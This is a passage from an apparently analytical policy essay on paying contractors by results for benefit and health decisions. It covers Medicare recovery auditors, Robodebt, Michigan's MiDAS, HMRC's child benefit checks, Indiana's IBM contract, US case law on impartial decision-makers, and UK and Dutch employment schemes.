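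This backlog grew even though the firms already had to refund their fees at every level of appeal, so the refund was not enough to prevent it. For stays from October 2013 onward, CMS barred the firms from questioning whether patients needed admission, and Congress extended the ban. The payments that the firms corrected fell from $2.57 billion in 2014 to $441 million in 2015, and CMS's *Recovery Auditing in Medicare Fee-For-Service for Fiscal Year 2015* attributes much of the fall to the ban. CMS contained the problem by taking the most disputed decisions away from the firms. The savings that Shi measured date from 2011 to 2015, so they are not evidence for the later contract's delayed fees and accuracy bonuses.

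### Paying for health instead of refusals

A purchaser can also avoid paying for refusals altogether. In December 2025, CMS announced one such programme, ACCESS, to start in July 2026. This voluntary ten-year model is for organisations that use technology, such as apps and remote monitoring, to help Medicare patients manage long-term conditions, including high blood pressure, diabetes, chronic pain and depression. The organisations receive regular payments for each patient, but earn the full amount only if enough of their patients reach health targets, such as a set reduction in blood pressure.

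Under these terms a firm gains nothing by denying care. It also has some reason to have a doctor review uncertain cases, since the review may help the patient reach the target. These terms come much closer than WISeR's to paying for what the public wants, even though WISeR adjusts its contractors' share of savings for quality.

It is hard to know what the firm achieved. People often sign up for help when their blood pressure is unusually high, and some readings would fall by the next visit without any treatment. A firm could also recruit patients who are likely to improve anyway, which is known as creaming. A target can also miss harm, since a reading may still count as a success when the firm's advice lowers a patient's blood pressure so far that the patient faints. ACCESS measures results over a year of care, so the first patients to join could not complete that year before mid-2027.

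### From hospitals to benefit claimants

The recovery audit contract relies heavily on providers to find the firms' mistakes, and hospitals are unusually good at this because they have billing staff, medical records and, in a typical case, thousands of dollars at stake. In 2013 providers appealed 30.7 per cent of overpayment findings. Even so, provider associations told GAO that their members may not appeal a wrong finding when doing so would cost more than it could recover. Someone who has lost a modest benefit has much more reason not to appeal.

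Refunds do little to deter wrongful refusals if few people appeal. Suppose every wrongful refusal would be overturned on appeal. The firm can then expect to keep 20 per cent of its fees for them if four in five people appeal, but 95 per cent if only one in twenty does. A bonus for winning appeals doesn't help either, because it also depends on the few cases that are appealed.

Hospitals can also wait for an appeal to be decided, because when a recovery auditor challenges a past payment, the hospital keeps the money through the first two levels of appeal. From 2012 to 2014 CMS tried letting the auditors review some claims before payment, and based their fees on the amounts they denied. Providers then went without the money while they appealed, and received no interest if they won. They also could not discuss a finding with the auditor first, because CMS considered this impractical when reviewers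 had only 30 days to decide. GAO reports that CMS regarded the trial as a success. Like those providers, a benefit claimant goes without the money during an appeal, but may need it for rent.

For this view to hold in welfare, random checks would have to catch wrong decisions, as appeals do for hospitals. The reviewer would need to sample refusals specifically and be independent of both the firm and the purchaser's savings target. The bonus would also have to be larger. A firm that received 20 per cent of savings, plus an extra 0.2 percentage points for each point of accuracy, would gain about as much in bonus from dropping its wrongful refusals as it lost in fees, and would still have to pay the doctor who found them.

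## The case that safeguards fail for reasons other than the payment method

Supporters and critics of payment by results both treat the contractor's pay as the main influence on its safeguards. Others think savings targets, rushed launches, poor data and weak supervision by the purchaser matter more. Their best evidence is that public agencies making their own decisions have wrongly taken money from thousands of people.

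The number of people wronged depends on three quantities:

Wrongful refusals = N × e × (1 − c)

Even without a commission, a finance ministry looking for savings can push the agency to flag more cases, incomplete data can raise the share flagged in error, and a shortage of trained staff can lower the share of those errors that a check catches before the person loses money.

### Debts without evidence in Australia and Michigan

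Under Robodebt, which ran from 2015 to 2019, the Australian government demanded money back from people who seemed to have received too much in benefits. Their entitlement depended on what they earned each fortnight, but officials often used an average instead. If the average was more than a person could earn before losing benefit, officials assumed an overpayment and raised a debt, according to an account on Self-Employed Australia's website. Suppose someone earns $26,000 in the first half of a year, then loses the job and correctly claims benefit for the second half. Averaged over the year's 26 fortnights, that is $1,000 each, so the person seems to have earned $13,000 while on benefit.

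The missing safeguard was evidence, such as payslips, of what the person had actually earned each fortnight. Catherine Holmes, who led the Royal Commission into the scheme, called averaging without other evidence "patently unreliable" in a preface reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). The commission also found that the scheme broke the law on calculating income, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary on the website of APRA, Australia's financial regulator. In 2020 the government settled a class action and cancelled every debt based even partly on averaging.

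Holmes criticised the rushed launch and the lengths to which public servants went "to oblige ministers on a quest for savings". Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* recounts that the scheme continued even though the tribunal that heard benefit appeals rejected averaging in numerous cases. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommended publishing first-level decisions that involve significant points of law. Publication would make it harder for a department to lose one person's case and treat everyone else as before.

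Robodebt did involve some payment by results. The government paid three debt collection firms about A$11.6 million on commission between 2015 and 2021, according to AUSPUBLAW's *Government Debt Collection After Robodebt*. The firms became involved only after the department had raised a debt, so their commissions cannot explain why the debts were wrong, although they gave the firms a reason to pursue people who owed nothing.

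Michigan's unemployment agency used a computer system called MiDAS to decide who qualified for benefits and who had committed fraud. Innocent people faced fines of tens of thousands of dollars, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). The agency did not say until autumn 2015 that employees would start double-checking the system's findings. State auditors concluded in 2016 that the agency also had to explain better why it was accusing people.

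The agency later re-examined about 28,000 fraud findings from 2013 to 2015. It reversed 47.5 per cent of those it reviewed in 2017, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). At that rate, it would reverse about 13,300 of the 28,000. The agency did not wait for people to appeal, so the rate avoids much of the bias in reversal rates based on appeals. Michigan is weaker evidence about causes, because neither the figures nor FOX 17's account of the audit explains why the agency began without staff checks or how it paid for the software.

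### Child benefit and the missing payroll check

HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, ended a contract that paid the firm Concentrix commission for checking tax credits. In 2025, it used its own staff to stop child benefit for parents who seemed to have moved abroad. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes what went wrong.

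The Home Office compared child benefit records with airline data and gave HMRC the names of people who seemed to have been away for more than 12 weeks. The data included passengers who had cancelled their trips. It also missed the return journeys of people who flew out of Northern Ireland and came home by road through Ireland.

In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff first searched payroll tax records for signs that the person still worked in the UK. This removed 12 per cent of the matches before HMRC contacted anyone. For the full launch, HMRC planned to use experienced staff from its tax credits work, but they were not available in time. It used temporary staff instead and moved the payroll check to the end of the process because it considered the check too complicated for them. As in the pilot, HMRC stopped the payments as soon as it opened a case, then asked for proof of residence.

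| | Pilot, 2024 | First rollout, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll check | Before HMRC stopped payments | After HMRC stopped payments |
| Period of travel data | 12 months | 5 years |
| Letter to people who had travelled to Europe | 6 pages | 14 pages, with over 70 questions |
| Ineligible, as a share of matches investigated | 54% | 38% |
| Eligible or cleared by the payroll check, same share | 46% | 59% |

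HMRC had not planned the longer data period and noticed it only after the rollout began. The last two rows also partly reflect a change in the standard of proof, because HMRC later let people confirm their eligibility by telephone.

HMRC stopped payments to 23,794 people, and by April 2026 it had confirmed that about 14,000 of them were entitled to the money. The missing payroll check explains only some of these errors. When HMRC brought back a simpler version of the check in the autumn, 5,327 payments were automatically restored. In the equation, N was 23,794 and e was 0.59, and running this simpler check first would have raised c from zero to about 0.38. Roughly 8,700 entitled people would still have lost their payments, because HMRC stopped the money before hearing from them. In the second rollout, from March 2026, it gave people a month to reply before stopping their payments.

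HMRC's internal auditors found that no senior official had overall responsibility for the exercise and that nobody had formally assessed the risk of moving the check. Staff had decided on the move at a workshop. HMRC measured the losses it prevented but had no direct measure of how claimants fared. It told the National Audit Office that staff, not software, made each decision to stop a payment. Having a person decide did little to protect claimants when that person lacked the payroll evidence.

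HMRC changed course within two to four weeks of the problems emerging, and it had no contractor to renegotiate with first. But Robodebt was also a government scheme, and it continued for years after the tribunal began ruling against income averaging.

### Indiana's contract with IBM

Indiana is harder to classify because a private firm did much of the work. In December 2006 the state signed a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract with IBM to process applications for food stamps, cash aid and Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Call centres and online forms replaced local caseworkers, although state officials still made the final decision on each claim. IBM's system had reached 59 of Indiana's 92 counties when the state cancelled the contract in 2009.

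*Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs* (Wu and Meyer, 2023) describes how people lost their benefits. Applicants reached a different worker each time they called, and a single missing document could lead to a refusal. The refusal letters did not specify the mistake. About 11,000 documents were waiting to be processed in December 2007, and by early 2009 nearly 283,000 had been lost.

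Wu and Meyer compared enrolment in the 59 counties with enrolment in 31 of the others, before and after the change. The recession hit both groups, so the comparison removes much of its influence. A year after the switch, IBM's system had reduced enrolment by 15 per cent for food stamps, 24 per cent for cash aid and 4 per cent for Medicaid. Much of the difference between cash aid and Medicaid arose because people had to prove their eligibility again every six months for cash aid but typically once a year for Medicaid. Medicaid enrolment was still 2 per cent lower four years after the state dropped the system.

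Some of the people who left the programmes may not have been entitled to them, so these figures do not measure wrongful refusals. But the people who dropped out when they had to renew tended to be poorer and disabled, so the system was probably not mainly removing people who did not need help. According to the Indiana Supreme Court's *State of Indiana v. International Business Machines Corporation* (2016), federal officials also reported that people were wrongly losing Medicaid and that others were refused without proper notice of their right to appeal.

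Very little of IBM's pay depended on speed. The state paid it more than $428 million over 36 months, or about $12 million a month, according to the Indiana Court of Appeals' *State of Indiana v. International Business Machines Corporation* (2014). If IBM missed a performance indicator, the state could deduct $500 to $5,000, which the state called "miniscule". The deduction for deciding claims late was the same as for failures in tasks such as scanning documents. Eleven indicators took effect early, in September 2008. If the state had deducted $5,000 for each of them every month, IBM would have lost $55,000 a month, less than 0.5 per cent of its average pay.

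The dates also make these deductions an unlikely cause of the original failures. IBM's system launched in the first counties in October 2007, almost a year before the indicators took effect, and late decisions appeared immediately. Stricter accuracy measures, with their own penalties and incentives, were due to start only once the system covered the whole state, so they never applied. The contract did allow deductions of $150,000 to $350,000 when IBM missed a critical rollout milestone. A late launch could therefore cost IBM at least 30 times as much as missing an indicator for late decisions.

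Indiana is therefore poor evidence that payment by results caused the harm, and fits better with Hart and colleagues' argument that a firm on a fixed price gains by spending less. The Indiana Lawyer's *State, IBM contest $62 million award for canceled welfare contract* reports that IBM's lawyer told the appeals court the firm's costs were going to be significantly more than the $10 million a month the state initially paid. The state later added $178 million to the contract for extra work, but IBM still had a reason to save on staff.

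Some evidence suggests that deadlines did distort decisions. Wu and Meyer, citing a 2018 book by Virginia Eubanks, report that call centre workers who were far behind sometimes recommended refusals early to make their work look more timely. The deductions were hardly large enough to justify this, but managers may have wanted good figures to keep the contract. The state did eventually cancel it. Indiana's Supreme Court ruled that IBM's repeated failures were serious enough to justify the cancellation, and in 2019 it affirmed $125 million in damages to the state (Indiana Courts, 2019).

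Governor Mitch Daniels blamed "a flawed concept" when he cancelled the contract, and said that IBM had tried hard. He had championed that concept, which makes the admission more credible. The trial judge blamed both "misguided government policy and overzealous corporate ambition" (Law360, 2012), although the Supreme Court later overturned his finding that IBM had not materially breached the contract. On the whole, the Indiana case supports the view that a badly designed service can do great harm under almost any form of payment, but it also shows that a fixed fee does not protect safeguards.

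### Savings targets inside government

Critics of payment by results can fairly reply to these cases that a government can also pay its own agencies for results. The Treasury gave HMRC money to hire staff for the child benefit exercise because of early pilot results, and HMRC projected savings of £14 for every £1 spent. Civil Service World's *HMRC dubbed 'cavalier' over Child Benefit fraud crackdown* reports that HMRC planned to add 180 staff across its child benefit and childcare work and expected a net saving of £355 million. Parallel Parliament's *Child Benefit* (2025) cites a Cabinet Office press release of 22 August 2025 headed "Child Benefit action to save £350 million from claimants abroad". At the time, HMRC was opening only a few hundred cases a week.

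An agency whose funding depends on the money it does not pay out has a similar incentive to a contractor paid a share of savings. The incentive is probably weaker for individual officials, who do not earn a bonus for stopping a family's benefit. But managers have to explain any shortfall in savings to the finance ministry, while wrongly refused claimants may never complain. HMRC had paid only £3,200 in compensation, to 51 people, by April 2026.

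The reply fits Robodebt well, because Holmes explicitly linked officials' conduct to the pursuit of savings. The Royal Commission also recommended that departments give the finance ministry the data behind their savings estimates so the ministry could test them. The reply is more speculative for child benefit. The National Audit Office traced the loss of the payroll check to a shortage of experienced staff, and did not find that the savings target caused it. The target may still explain why HMRC went ahead without those staff, but a department with no target could make the same mistake.

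These cases show that safeguards can fail without a commission on refusals, but not that a commission is harmless, since it might make an already careless agency worse. The cases are also well known because the safeguards failed, so they don't show how often agencies with savings targets keep their safeguards, or whether contractors fail more often than agencies do.

### A comparison that could separate the explanations

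A fair test would compare similar decisions made for the same agency under different forms of payment. HMRC has stopped benefits through both Concentrix and its own staff, but the two cases involved different benefits and data. Wu and Meyer's study has better controls, but Indiana brought in the contractor and the call centres at the same time, so the study cannot isolate the effect of how the state paid the contractor.

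HMRC could run a much better test by dividing one batch of travel matches at random among four teams. Two teams would be HMRC staff, one with a savings target and one without. The other two would work for a contractor, one on a fixed fee and one on a share of savings. All four would have the same data, letters and training, and enough staff to do the payroll check. Independent reviewers would then make fresh decisions on a random sample of each team's cases, without knowing which team had handled them.

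If all four teams made about the same number of wrongful refusals, the cause would be something they shared, such as the data. If the savings target and the share of savings both led to more wrongful refusals, critics would be right that pressure for results does harm inside government as well as outside it. If only the team paid a share of savings made more, that payment method would be the likely cause.

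Suppose wrongful refusals made up 5 per cent of one team's cases and 8 per cent of another's. The reviewers would have to re-examine a little over 1,000 cases from each team to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Between August and October 2025, HMRC opened more than five times as many cases as the whole trial would need.

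## The case that some decisions should never be paid for by result

Under the argument from impartiality, whoever decides what a person is entitled to should not gain from the answer, even if their decisions are as accurate as anyone else's. Most of the debate between supporters and critics of payment by results is instead about how claimants fare. Suppose two firms each decide 1,000 benefit claims and each gets 50 wrong. One earns a fixed fee, and the other earns a fifth of the money it refuses to pay out. The firms are equally accurate, but on this view everyone who applied to the firm on commission has grounds for complaint, including the people it was right to refuse.

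The argument has four premises. Someone with a legal entitlement has a right to a decision that depends only on the rules and the evidence. A fee that depends on the answer gives the decider a reason to prefer one answer that is unrelated to the rules or the evidence. Usually nobody can tell whether the fee affected a particular case, because an honest reviewer could have decided a doubtful claim either way. Finally, a government can nearly always pay for the decision in some other way, so it doesn't need to create doubt about whether the fee affected the answer.

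Even so, one could ask what a correctly refused claimant has lost. In *Marshall v. Jerrico, Inc.* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court gave two reasons for requiring neutral decision-makers. Neutrality helps prevent mistakes, and it assures people that the person hearing their case is not already against them. If a firm on commission and salaried officials have the same error rate, only the second reason remains. It has some force, because claimants cannot take their claims elsewhere. But suppose the firm made 30 errors per 1,000 claims and the officials made 60. Insisting on impartiality would then mean 30 more wrong decisions per 1,000 claims, and it is hard to believe that claimants would prefer that. The argument against paying for these decisions by result is therefore more convincing as a strong presumption than as an absolute rule.

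### Judges who gained from convictions

American courts developed the principle largely in cases about small local courts. During Prohibition, Ohio let village mayors try people for liquor offences committed anywhere in the county. The mayor of North College Hill, a village of about 1,100 people, earned $12 for convicting a man named Tumey and would have earned nothing for acquitting him. These fees added about $100 a month to the mayor's salary.

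In *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed Tumey's conviction. Chief Justice Taft wrote that due process rules out any procedure that offers "a possible temptation to the average man as a judge" to favour the state. He accepted that some mayors would not be swayed by $12 a conviction. Ohio argued that the evidence clearly showed Tumey was guilty and that the mayor had imposed the minimum fine. Taft replied that, whatever the evidence, "he had the right to have an impartial judge", so Tumey did not have to show that the mayor had got anything wrong.

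Taft looked for an English precedent for paying judges only when they convicted, and found none. Under a statute of 1388, English justices of the peace drew four shillings a day from a fund of fines, whichever side lost. English common law was even stricter about poor relief. Each parish taxed its residents to support its poor, and two justices could order a pauper's removal to another parish. The order was unlawful if either justice lived in the parish the pauper was leaving, because that justice paid the parish's tax and so stood to gain a tiny share of the savings. Many American courts later relaxed the rule for interests this small, such as one taxpayer's interest in a $20 fine.

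In *Ward v. Monroeville* (1972), the mayor earned nothing extra for convicting anyone, but his court's fines and fees supplied between 37 and 51 per cent of the village's revenue each year from 1964 to 1968. Justice Brennan wrote for the majority that a mayor's responsibility for village finances could be enough to tempt him to convict. Two dissenting justices would not assume that mayors broke their oaths, and wanted courts to look for bias case by case. That would spare honest mayors, but defendants would have to prove bias, which they can seldom observe.

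A Georgia justice of the peace earned $5 for each search warrant he issued and nothing for those he refused. He admitted in testimony that the money had entered his mind, and called this "only human nature". Georgia's highest court dismissed the $5 as trivial and compared it to a notary's fee, which depended on the length of the testimony taken. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected both points in *Connally v. Georgia* (1977).

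A fee for each claim closed is the same whether the claim is approved or denied, just as a notary's fee is the same whatever the witness says. A share of savings depends on the decision, like a fee paid only when a warrant is issued. The impartiality argument therefore applies directly to share-of-savings payment, but it applies to per-claim fees only when one answer is quicker to give than the other.

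### Medicare's private hearing officers

In 1982 the Court considered whether private companies could run the final appeal on a public entitlement. Insurers such as Blue Shield of California processed Medicare claims for doctors' services. If an insurer refused a claim, the patient could ask for a review by another of its employees. If at least $100 was in dispute, the patient could then have a hearing before an officer chosen by the insurer, but could not appeal that officer's decision. Five of the seven people who had served as Blue Shield's hearing officers were its current or former employees.

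A lower court found these hearings unconstitutional, but in *Schweiker v. McClure* (1982) the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It presumed that the officers were unbiased and left it to the patients to prove otherwise. Justice Powell wrote that the officers' ties to the insurers would matter only if the insurers themselves had a bias or an interest in the result. He found no sign of bias and no "proof of financial interest on the part of the carriers". The government paid the insurers' administrative costs and the officers' salaries, the money for claims came from a federal trust fund, and the insurers' contracts required them to follow federal standards.

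His reasoning therefore relied heavily on the insurers having no money at stake. A share-of-savings fee would give them a stake, and an officer who depended on the insurer for work would decide whether it kept the fee. A court could then hardly presume impartiality on the same grounds. But the ruling concerned final decisions, so it would not settle a case where an independent judge can reconsider the contractor's refusals.

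The case also shows how little impartiality can have to do with accuracy. Between 1975 and 1978, the insurers changed at least part of their own decision in 51 to 57 per cent of the cases they reviewed. Hearing officers changed 42 to 51 per cent of the refusals that reached them. Only a fraction of claimants appealed, but the refusals they contested often proved wrong, and the Court still upheld the system. It had earlier struck down a different system even though the man convicted under it may well have been guilty.

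### Tax auditors and prosecutors on commission

Some American states have restricted commission for people who only advise the decision-maker. Chatham County in Georgia hired a private firm, Atlantic Resources, to audit businesses' property tax returns, and agreed to pay it 35 per cent of any additional tax collected and all of the first-year penalties. In *Sears, Roebuck & Company v. Parsons*, Hunt (1991) held for the state's Supreme Court that the contract was void because the firm's "financial stake in the amount of tax collected" threatened fairness, even though the firm only recommended assessments. Hunt cited no evidence that the firm had recommended a wrong assessment.

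Georgia's Court of Appeals later applied the same reasoning to private lawyers whom prosecutors hired for forfeiture cases, in which the state tries to keep seized property. It held that their contingency fees violated public policy, according to a law firm's summary, *Court of Appeals Bans Contingency Fees to Special Prosecutors*.

These restrictions are based on state policy, and legislatures can lift them. Hunt noted that North Dakota and Nebraska had expressly allowed contingency fees for collecting overdue taxes. Congress also chose to pay Medicare's recovery auditors on commission. American law therefore has no general ban on paying investigators by results.

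The Tax Executives Institute's *State and Local Tax Policy Statement Regarding Contingency Fee Audit Arrangements* describes an automated example from Washington, D.C. The institute represents corporate tax executives, who have an obvious interest in weaker audits. A contractor used software that compared companies' profits with their industry average and proposed higher tax bills for those that fell short. The contractor had to complete 96 assessments over four years and received 14 to 16 per cent of the money recovered. It chose which companies to assess and had to supply expert witnesses if they challenged the results. Most American jurisdictions consider it improper to pay an expert witness a fee that depends on the outcome, so the institute argues that this part of the arrangement broke established ethical rules.

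### Are first decisions different?

A contractor that screens claims might say it is more like a prosecutor than a judge. Taft accepted in Tumey's case that a state may pay informers a percentage of the money it recovers. The Court went further in the Jerrico case. A Labor Department official had fined a restaurant company $103,000 for employing children illegally, and the department could use such fines to cover its enforcement costs. The company objected and received a new hearing before an administrative law judge, who cut the fine to $18,500.

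The Supreme Court found that the official had acted as a prosecutor, so he did not need to be as neutral as a judge. He had to prove his case at the hearing, his salary was fixed, and the fines came to less than 1 per cent of the agency's budget. The justices left open how large a personal stake a prosecutor may have. The ruling therefore offers little support to a firm that earns a fee on each refusal.

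The comparison between a screening firm and a prosecutor also holds only if someone impartial decides the case before a refusal takes effect. The restaurant company could contest its fine before the decision became final, but a claimant usually goes without the money from the day of the refusal and has to start the challenge.

An independent appeal can correct a biased first decision for people who appeal, but everyone else is left with the decision of a firm that profited from it. In the Monroeville case, Brennan held that even defendants who could have a completely new trial were entitled to an impartial judge the first time. He also saw nothing to suggest that the possibility of reversal would reduce the incentive to convict. Taking back a firm's payment for overturned decisions would reduce its incentive somewhat, but only if enough people appeal.

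Salaried officials also have interests of their own, because they have targets to meet and managers who decide on their promotion. When patients in the Medicare case complained that the health secretary had warned insurers to control the overuse of services, the Supreme Court replied that this only showed he took seriously his duty to pay valid claims and no others. For institutions, the size of the stake matters. The Court accepted a stake in fines worth less than 1 per cent of an agency's budget, but not one worth more than a third of the village of Monroeville's revenue. HMRC, which received money for staff because it expected to save on child benefit, falls somewhere between a neutral agency and Monroeville. Its case is a good reason to limit savings targets inside government, but it does little to justify adding a commission to the pressures that officials already face.

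### When an AI system recommends and a person signs

An official's signature does not always show who made the decision. In Gardendale, Alabama, a private company supervised people on probation and collected $40 a month from each of them. Three of those people alleged that a judge signed blank sentencing forms and the company filled them in, typically putting down 24 months of probation where the judge had ordered 12. The extra year could bring in another $480 per person. In *Harper v. Professional Probation Services Inc* (Newsom, 2020), a federal appeals court took these allegations as true and held that the company had acted as a judge, because its additions were binding and no judge reviewed them afterwards.

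An official who approves a batch of AI refusals without opening the files is in a similar position to that judge. The comparison is not exact, because the official signs after the system has produced its answers and could still read them, but this difference matters only if the official would notice a wrong one. To test that, a purchaser could secretly reverse 100 recommendations, count how many the officials catch, and correct the rest before they take effect. If officials catch 90, the system is advising, but if they catch only 10, it is in effect deciding, and the firm behind it should not earn a share of the savings. Experiments are needed to find out how often hurried reviewers catch such errors.

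Georgia's rule for tax auditors would forbid a commission on the advice even when officials catch most errors. That seems too strict if the official has the evidence, enough time and no share in the fee. But if the person who signs works for the firm on commission, nobody in the process is independent of the fee.

Commission is easier to defend for a system that only chooses which claims officials should check and leaves the decision to them, as long as people keep receiving their money during the check. In its child benefit exercise, HMRC stopped payments during the check, so being selected had the same immediate effect as a refusal.

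A $200 fee for refusing a claim benefits the AI system's owner, not the system, so the temptation that Taft described falls on the people who train the system and set the confidence level at which it recommends refusal. If a small change to that level produces 10 more refusals per 1,000 claims, the firm earns another $2,000 without any reviewer having to be dishonest about any case. For the decision to be impartial, someone with no share in the savings would have to choose that level.

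## Do contractors neglect what they are not paid for? Employment, probation and social impact bonds

Critics of payment by results predict that contractors will neglect whatever earns them nothing. Most of the evidence comes from schemes that help people find work, stay out of prison or keep a home. In the largest of these schemes, some contractors clearly gave less help to people who seemed unlikely to earn them a fee. It is harder to tell how much the form of payment was to blame, because the contractors were also short of money for other reasons.

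### Nine prices for a job

The Work Programme gave its contractors up to two years with each participant and left them free to choose what help to offer. About 90 per cent of the possible payment depended on the person finding and keeping a job. Officials divided participants into nine payment groups and set higher fees for people who were harder to place, because contractors in earlier schemes had neglected them, a practice known as parking. A contractor could earn up to £3,810 for a young jobseeker and up to £13,720 for someone who had recently come off an older sickness benefit.

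An example with invented numbers shows what the higher fees were for. Suppose it costs £600 to help someone properly, and the contractor earns £4,000 for each person who finds a job. Someone with a 35 per cent chance of a job brings in £1,400 on average without any help, and help that raises the chance to 55 per cent adds £800. If help raises another person's chance from 2 to 7 per cent, it adds only £200, so the contractor would lose money by providing it. The fee for that person would have to be £12,000 just to cover the cost of the help.

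This works only if people in the same group need roughly the same help. The groups were based mainly on which benefit a person claimed, and that was a poor guide to how much help they needed. *Support for All in the UK Work Programme?* (Rees, Whitworth and Carter, 2014) quotes a contractor whose client carried a mirror to ward off evil spirits. The client was classed as an ordinary jobseeker, so the contractor was offered one of the lower fees for him.

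Carter and Whitworth (2015), in *Creaming and Parking in Quasi-Marketised Welfare-to-Work Schemes*, used a national household survey to measure the problem. For about a year, they followed 528 respondents who would have belonged to four of the nine payment groups. About 18 per cent found work that lasted long enough to trigger a fee, but a person's payment group barely predicted whether they would do so. A statistical model based on personal characteristics did better. About 37 per cent of the tenth it ranked most likely to succeed did so, compared with under 2 per cent of the tenth it ranked least likely.

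That gap is probably overstated, because each tenth contained only about 50 people and the researchers checked the model on the same people they used to build it. Being likely to find work is also different from being likely to benefit from help. Still, a contractor that could guess even roughly who would succeed had a strong reason to sort people within each group. The survey can't show whether contractors did so.

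### Who got the help

Rees and colleagues interviewed four of the main contractors and 14 of their subcontractors in two areas, along with other people in the industry, and some said that this neglect did happen. One subcontractor described rating people red, amber or green on their first day. Advisers saw green clients once or twice a week and amber clients once a fortnight, while a red client might get a monthly phone call. Staff avoided the word "parking", this person said, "but it's happening". Another subcontractor thought outsiders were mistaking slow progress for neglect, because someone in treatment for addiction may not be ready to look for work.

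Contractors' budgets are consistent with the first account. When they bid, contractors planned to spend an average of £1,360 on each new claimant of Employment and Support Allowance, a benefit for people whose health limits their work. By 2014 they planned to spend £630, according to estimates from 20 contracts that the National Audit Office reviewed. They planned to spend more, £870, on each person in the largest group of ordinary jobseekers, although the fee for placing someone with poor health was higher.

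Contractors cut planned spending on these claimants by 54 per cent, about as much as the fees they were likely to earn from them fell. The government had expected 22 per cent to get a job, but only 11 per cent of those who completed the programme did, which halved the average job fee per person. Under payment by results, a group that does worse than forecast brings in less money for its own support, which may make it do worse still. Contractors also gave other reasons for the cut, such as a switch to group sessions, which they considered suitable for people further from work.

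Officials could not tell how much parking was going on. They had let the 18 contractors write their own minimum standards of service, which produced 212 standards, too many to monitor effectively. Officials checked 1,000 case files a month and found that 46 per cent of participants had had no contact with their contractor for two months. But the sample included people who had already left the programme, and nobody broke the figure down by payment group.

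People with health problems also did about as well as before, with a success rate of 11 per cent compared with an estimated 12 per cent under an earlier programme. The new fees therefore neither solved the problem nor clearly made it worse. Rees and colleagues found that disabled participants got fewer jobs than others in every one of the 40 contracts. They acknowledged that this doesn't prove parking, and disabled people would probably have found fewer jobs even with equal help.

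The Department for Work and Pensions' *Work Programme evaluation* (2014), which independent research institutes carried out, concluded that the price differences had little effect on whom contractors helped. Contractors found the price list too complicated to manage by, and thought that supporting some people would cost more than the fee. Closer supervision seems to have had more effect. The department set performance targets for three of the groups, and by 2014 contractors had moved some support towards one of them, people on sickness benefits. They had also moved some towards the people readiest for work, which probably left less for everyone else.

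The same evaluation also covered sanctions, the part of the programme closest to judging claims. A contractor could report someone for missing a compulsory activity, and officials then decided whether to cut the person's benefit. Some contractors let advisers decide when to report a breach, while others reported every breach automatically. The researchers found tentative evidence that automatic reporting led to more sanctions that officials later cancelled or overturned. Contractors earned nothing for a sanction, so this finding is evidence about the value of advisers' judgement rather than the effect of fees.

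The programme still appears to have helped people into work. *The Work Programme – A quantitative impact assessment* (Kay and Marlow, 2020) compared jobseekers aged 25 and over who reached a year on benefit just before the programme closed to new participants in March 2017 with those who reached it just after. Over the next two years, the earlier group averaged 17 more days in work. Only 38 per cent of that group joined the programme, so if it had no effect on the others, participants gained about 46 days in work on average. Participants also spent about 70 fewer days on benefit.

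Kay and Marlow studied only the largest payment group, in the programme's last months, and did not study the people contractors were most likely to neglect. They also compared the programme with no programme at all, so a scheme with the same advisers on a fixed fee might have done as well or better.

The Work Programme also shows how a bonus can reward a change unrelated to performance. Officials judged contractors by dividing the jobs achieved in a year by the number of people referred that year. Suppose a contractor receives 1,000 people a year and finds jobs for 300, a rate of 30 per cent. If referrals then drop to 600, but people who joined earlier still find 300 jobs, the rate rises to 50 per cent. Something similar happened in 2014–15, when all 40 contracts were set to qualify for bonuses worth £31 million. An accurate measure would have produced £6 million. A purchaser that divided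 this year's successful appeals by this year's refusals would make the same mistake.

### From half the pay to all of it

The Dutch benefit administration's contracts are a better test of the effect of payment, because the administration changed how it paid private contractors while they went on doing the same kind of work. Between 2002 and 2005 it sent them about 244,000 unemployed and disabled people. It typically paid half the price as a fixed sum and the other half when a person got a job. It then moved some types of client to contracts that paid only when a person got a job, and by 2005 these covered more than half of new participants.

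Contractors found jobs for 43 per cent of clients when their pay depended entirely on results, compared with 32 per cent when it depended only partly on them. Most of this difference arose because the administration had reserved full results pay mainly for clients with good job prospects. Koning and Heinrich (2013), in *Cream Skimming, Parking, and Other Intended and Unintended Effects*, corrected for this using difference-in-differences. They took the change in the job placement rate among types of client that moved to full results pay, and subtracted the change over the same years among types that did not. For example, if the rate rose from 40 to 45 per cent in the first group and from 30 to 33 per cent in the second, the estimated effect would be two percentage points.

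Koning and Heinrich's actual estimate was 2.1 points. Their method assumes that both sets of clients would otherwise have followed the same trend, but the estimate barely changed when they relaxed that assumption. The extra placements were all in jobs with contracts of six to twelve months, and placements in longer jobs did not rise.

| Effect of moving to full results pay, in percentage points | Unemployed people | Disabled people |
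|---|---|---|
| Found a job | +2.8 | +1.2, not statistically significant |
| Found a job with a contract of more than 12 months | +0.5, not statistically significant | −2.1, weak evidence |
| Contractor sent the person back | −0.1, not statistically significant | +1.4 |
| Did not start for another reason | −0.1, not statistically significant | +5.5 |

Contractors found more jobs for unemployed clients and showed no sign of gaming the contract with this group. They sent more disabled clients back to the administration, and more disabled clients never started. Some of those who never started may have found work on their own, but a contractor can also discourage people it doesn't want.

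Parking was harder to observe, because Koning and Heinrich had no record of what contractors spent on each person. They reasoned that if contractors concentrated on the most employable clients, those clients would find work sooner while the rest waited. Among disabled people who found jobs, those under full results pay did so nearly a fifth faster, a bigger difference than the change in placement rates could explain. Koning and Heinrich read this as a sign of parking. This evidence is indirect because better help for everyone could also shorten the search, though it would probably also have led more disabled people to find jobs.

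Two features of the Dutch contracts probably kept the gaming small. Contractors sent back only about 2 per cent of people overall, because they knew they could lose future work if they sent back too many. Caseworkers had also rated most of the disabled people under fully results-based contracts as having good prospects, so the study offers little evidence about those furthest from work.

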